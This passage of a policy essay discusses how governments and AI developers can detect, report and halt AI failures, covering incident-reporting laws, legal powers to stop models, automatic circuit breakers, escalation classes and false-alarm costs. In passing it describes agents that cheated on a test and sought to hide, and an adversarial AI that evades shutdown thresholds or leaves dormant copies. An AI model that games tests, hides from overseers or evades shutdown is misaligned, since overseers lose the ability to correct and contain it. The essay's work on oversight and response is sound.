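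Ortega's definition is much broader. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument, including a near miss, would count as an incident. But his proposal covers only publicly released models, and the July attack came from an internal test, so the proposal would not have covered it either. He notes that developers could also write such cases for internal use.

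The penalties are also modest. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would cost less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

Short deadlines produce incomplete reports, and the prompt but false report from Chernobyl's director shows the danger of relying on early reports. California and New York sensibly let companies file an amended report later. The recipient also has to be ready to read reports when they arrive. Services Australia left OpenAI's email unread for almost 36 hours, about half the 72 hours that New York allows for sending a report.

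Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Inspectors would probably shorten the reporting lag the most, because the government would already have someone in the building. They would also make the government less dependent on the company's account.

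The federal government announced a duty to report incidents before it had a process for receiving the reports. In October 2026, the White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, then put a defence official in charge of designing that process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies published advice on handling incidents during training the next day, but following it is voluntary.

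A bill in Congress would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). So 72 hours may become the usual American deadline for such reports. That would be quick enough for a harm that doubles weekly but far too slow for one that doubles hourly.

### Who can order a model stopped

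A report of an AI failure shortens the response only if somebody can act on it. A developer can stop its own model but may not think this is necessary, and few governments have a clear power to force it to.

SB 53 does not require a kill switch, a means of shutting a model down at once. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, did require one, but the governor vetoed it. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 noted that developers would have to disclose information about their ability to shut a model down, but would not have to maintain that ability. New York's reporting rules let officials review a report and pass it to other agencies, but don't let them stop the model.

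The European Commission has more authority. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power is better suited to a dangerous product than to a sudden emergency. The Commission may first evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and Article 93 sets no emergency timetable. Market withdrawal also does little about a model the company has never released, such as the internal model behind much of the July attack.

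In the United States, Anthropic has drafted a bill that would create a narrow federal power to halt an AI model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the halt, and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

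Anthropic benefits from limits on who can stop its products. But a government could use a broad stop power to punish a company it dislikes, so asking for a judge's involvement is reasonable. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours. Gathering the evidence, most of which the developer would hold, would probably take longer.

The bill is an early draft and competes with other proposals. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), mandatory kill switches have support in both parties, but divided government is likely to make the timing of any law uncertain.

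Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance, with courts able to review their use. These powers would let officials demand data quickly and restrict a system temporarily. China has done some planning for such emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and non-binding technical guidance sets out four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues think much of the practical work remains.

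Within an hour of the first crash on 11 September 2001, American officials had used their power to halt civilian flights nationwide. A hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46, and a second hit it at 9:03. At about 9:25, the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre stopped all take-offs nationwide. At 9:42, its staff learned that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, then ordered every civilian aircraft in American airspace to land at the nearest airport.

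It was Sliney's first day in the job and nobody had given such an order before, but he did not wait for approval. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely, and soon after noon no ordinary flights were left in the air.

Sliney could act 56 minutes after the first crash partly because smaller versions of the measure were already in use. Controllers routinely held flights on the ground during storms, and every pilot knew how to divert. But shooting down a hijacked airliner needed approval from the president or vice-president, which reached the air defence staff at 10:31, after the last hijacked plane had crashed.

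The landing order was also too late to stop the four hijackings. Three of the planes had already crashed when Sliney gave it, and the fourth crashed 21 minutes later. The order could only have prevented further attacks, and no others are known to have been under way. The order is good evidence of how quickly one person with clear authority can act, but weaker evidence that acting this quickly is enough.

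Sliney's order was very disruptive, but the government could reverse it, and airlines began flying again two days later. AI companies could similarly let the engineer on call pause any test without asking a manager, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. Someone more senior would have to decide whether to stop all of a company's models, because a mistake would do much more damage.

### Automatic stops and escalation

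An automatic stop lets institutions decide before a crisis what will trigger a halt. American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, though neither halt applies near the end of the day. At 20 per cent they close until the next day. Everyone knows the thresholds beforehand, so nobody has to argue about them while prices are falling.

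A similar stop for an AI agent needs something to measure, a threshold, an action and a rule for restarting. For example, software could monitor the agent's network connections. If the agent contacted an address outside an approved list, the software would freeze the agent and cut its connection, and only a person could restart it. A stop like this might have saved nearly all the two hours OpenAI allegedly took to end the 20 September training run.

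Gruetzemacher adds that these circuit breakers must fail safely, meaning that the system should disconnect if someone damages the mechanism. The breakers suit accidental losses of control because breaking the connection between the systems ends the problem, and operators can then investigate and restart.

An adversarial AI system would work against the response, perhaps by learning the threshold and staying just below it, or by waiting for the restart and trying again. So Gruetzemacher prefers escalation in this case, with each step approved at a higher level and kept in place until people verify that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures into three classes by severity.

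| Class | Accidental failure | Adversarial failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, defensive AI |
| 1: restrictions on important infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting of national networks | Shutdown of networks or computing centres |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across borders | Shutdown of power and production |

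Escalation is slow in the cases where speed would matter most. A Class 2 shutdown could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher wants extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level first, though he admits the evidence may not come quickly. He also considers having infrastructure operators shut down by default if they cannot reach anyone in charge. This would avoid waiting for a decision, but a broken communication line could then trigger a catastrophic shutdown.

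He suggests investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power partly because this would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. This is a good argument, because leaders hesitate partly over the damage a shutdown would cause, and reducing that damage can shorten the decision lag. The preparations would also be useful in a storm or a war.

Responders may not know at first whether a failure is accidental or adversarial. The agents in the July attack were trying to cheat on a test, which sounds like an accident of training, but they also looked for ways to hide. It is probably safest to let a circuit breaker act first and then assume an adversary until investigators find evidence otherwise. Restarting too early is especially risky because, as Gruetzemacher warns, a contained system could leave dormant copies on other devices.

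### Which capabilities a government needs

In their August 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. To avoid picking only familiar scenarios, they chose three yes-or-no features for each kind and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. For loss of control, the features were whether only a few people had access to the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had begun to improve itself.

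They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters judged whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored each capability's effectiveness and side effects from one to three. The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65.

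Loss of control was the most demanding case. Some of its scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Suppose each of the 12 has a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is

0.9^12 ≈ 28 per cent

A government could therefore be well prepared in every area and still be likely to fail. It would also gain little by fixing one weakness at a time.

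The count of 12 is uncertain. Raters counted a capability as necessary if another necessary measure depended on it, so several of the 12 may reflect the same need. The team preferred more severe scenarios when several fitted the same combination. The ratings also assume a generic, competent government rather than a real one.

The ranking of capabilities may be more useful. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies the team tried, but they were rarely decisive. When the team counted only capabilities that could change the outcome of a crisis, containing a deployed model ranked highest, at 32 per cent of scenarios, and mobilising institutions fell to 4 per cent.

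Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with two steps that require few resources: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. Both would save time even if the rest of the ranking is wrong. With a list of contacts, Australia's AI Safety Institute might have learned of the Medicare breach sooner.

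### Across borders

A government cannot order a shutdown in another country, so it may need to warn or persuade a rival quickly. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

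A direct channel between governments can save hours. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officials in Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The two governments set up a hotline the next year. But a channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

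The new channel would therefore be most useful for incidents that both governments want to stop, such as an AI system spreading through computers in both countries. It would be less useful if one government suspected the other of causing the incident, or if reporting it would reveal a secret project. Agreeing in advance on which incidents to report, and practising with harmless examples, would probably help more than a faster connection.

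Governments can also draft treaties before a crisis. Chatham House gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed on it.

The draft saved writing time once governments were willing to act, but it did not persuade them to act. The amendment took effect only in January 2019. The treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents is a better example of speed, because its negotiators could build on guidelines from the year before Chernobyl.

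Even a finished treaty text would come too late for the fastest failures. Gruetzemacher suggests agreeing beforehand on protocols for simultaneous shutdowns in several countries. Chatham House notes that international organisations can prepare procedures within their existing mandates and use them without a new agreement. Such protocols and procedures would be more useful than a treaty in the first days, though a treaty could help prevent the next failure.

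### The cost of false alarms

Faster responses will produce more false alarms, because officials will act on weaker evidence. A well-known false alarm led to the American swine flu vaccination of 1976. In February, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

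Vaccinations began on 1 October, 240 days after the soldier died. Manufacturers needed months to make the vaccine, and their insurers refused to cover it until Congress accepted liability in August. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The government stopped the programme in December because some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, and around 30 vaccinated people with the disorder died. The virus never spread widely beyond the base.

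A bad outcome does not prove that the decision was wrong. A simple rule is to act when

probability of the harm × harm that acting would avoid > cost of acting

Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, roughly as many as the one in 1968, and that vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. If vaccination itself caused 30 deaths, the programme could be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 30 in 50,000, or 0.06 per cent. In March, many experts would have put the chance much higher.

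But this compares vaccination with doing nothing, and officials could also have stored the vaccine and waited for another outbreak. If waiting would still have prevented 40,000 deaths in a pandemic, vaccinating at once would have prevented only 10,000 more, and the threshold would rise to 0.3 per cent. By October, nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere for months, so the chance of a pandemic had fallen and the case for waiting was stronger.

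Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating the production and use of the vaccine as one decision. Making the vaccine early was a sensible way to save time, but officials could have set a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak, and reviewed the evidence before October.

The same separation would help with AI. Governments and companies can test a shutdown procedure, draft an emergency order or prepare a backup system long before they know whether they will need it. These steps shorten the implementation lag, and a false alarm at that stage wastes only some money and staff time.

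The rule also helps decide which stops should be automatic. If pausing one test costs $100,000 and could prevent a $50 million breach, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is above one in 500. If shutting down many data centres costs $5 billion and could prevent $50 billion in damage, the chance of that damage has to be above one in ten. It is reasonable to pause the test automatically on weak evidence, but people should usually decide whether to shut down the data centres.

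The rule is less helpful for an irreversible catastrophe. The possible harm is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any measure, and nobody can estimate such probabilities well. Repeated false alarms also do harm that is easy to overlook, because people who have sat through several unnecessary shutdowns may ignore or disable the next one.
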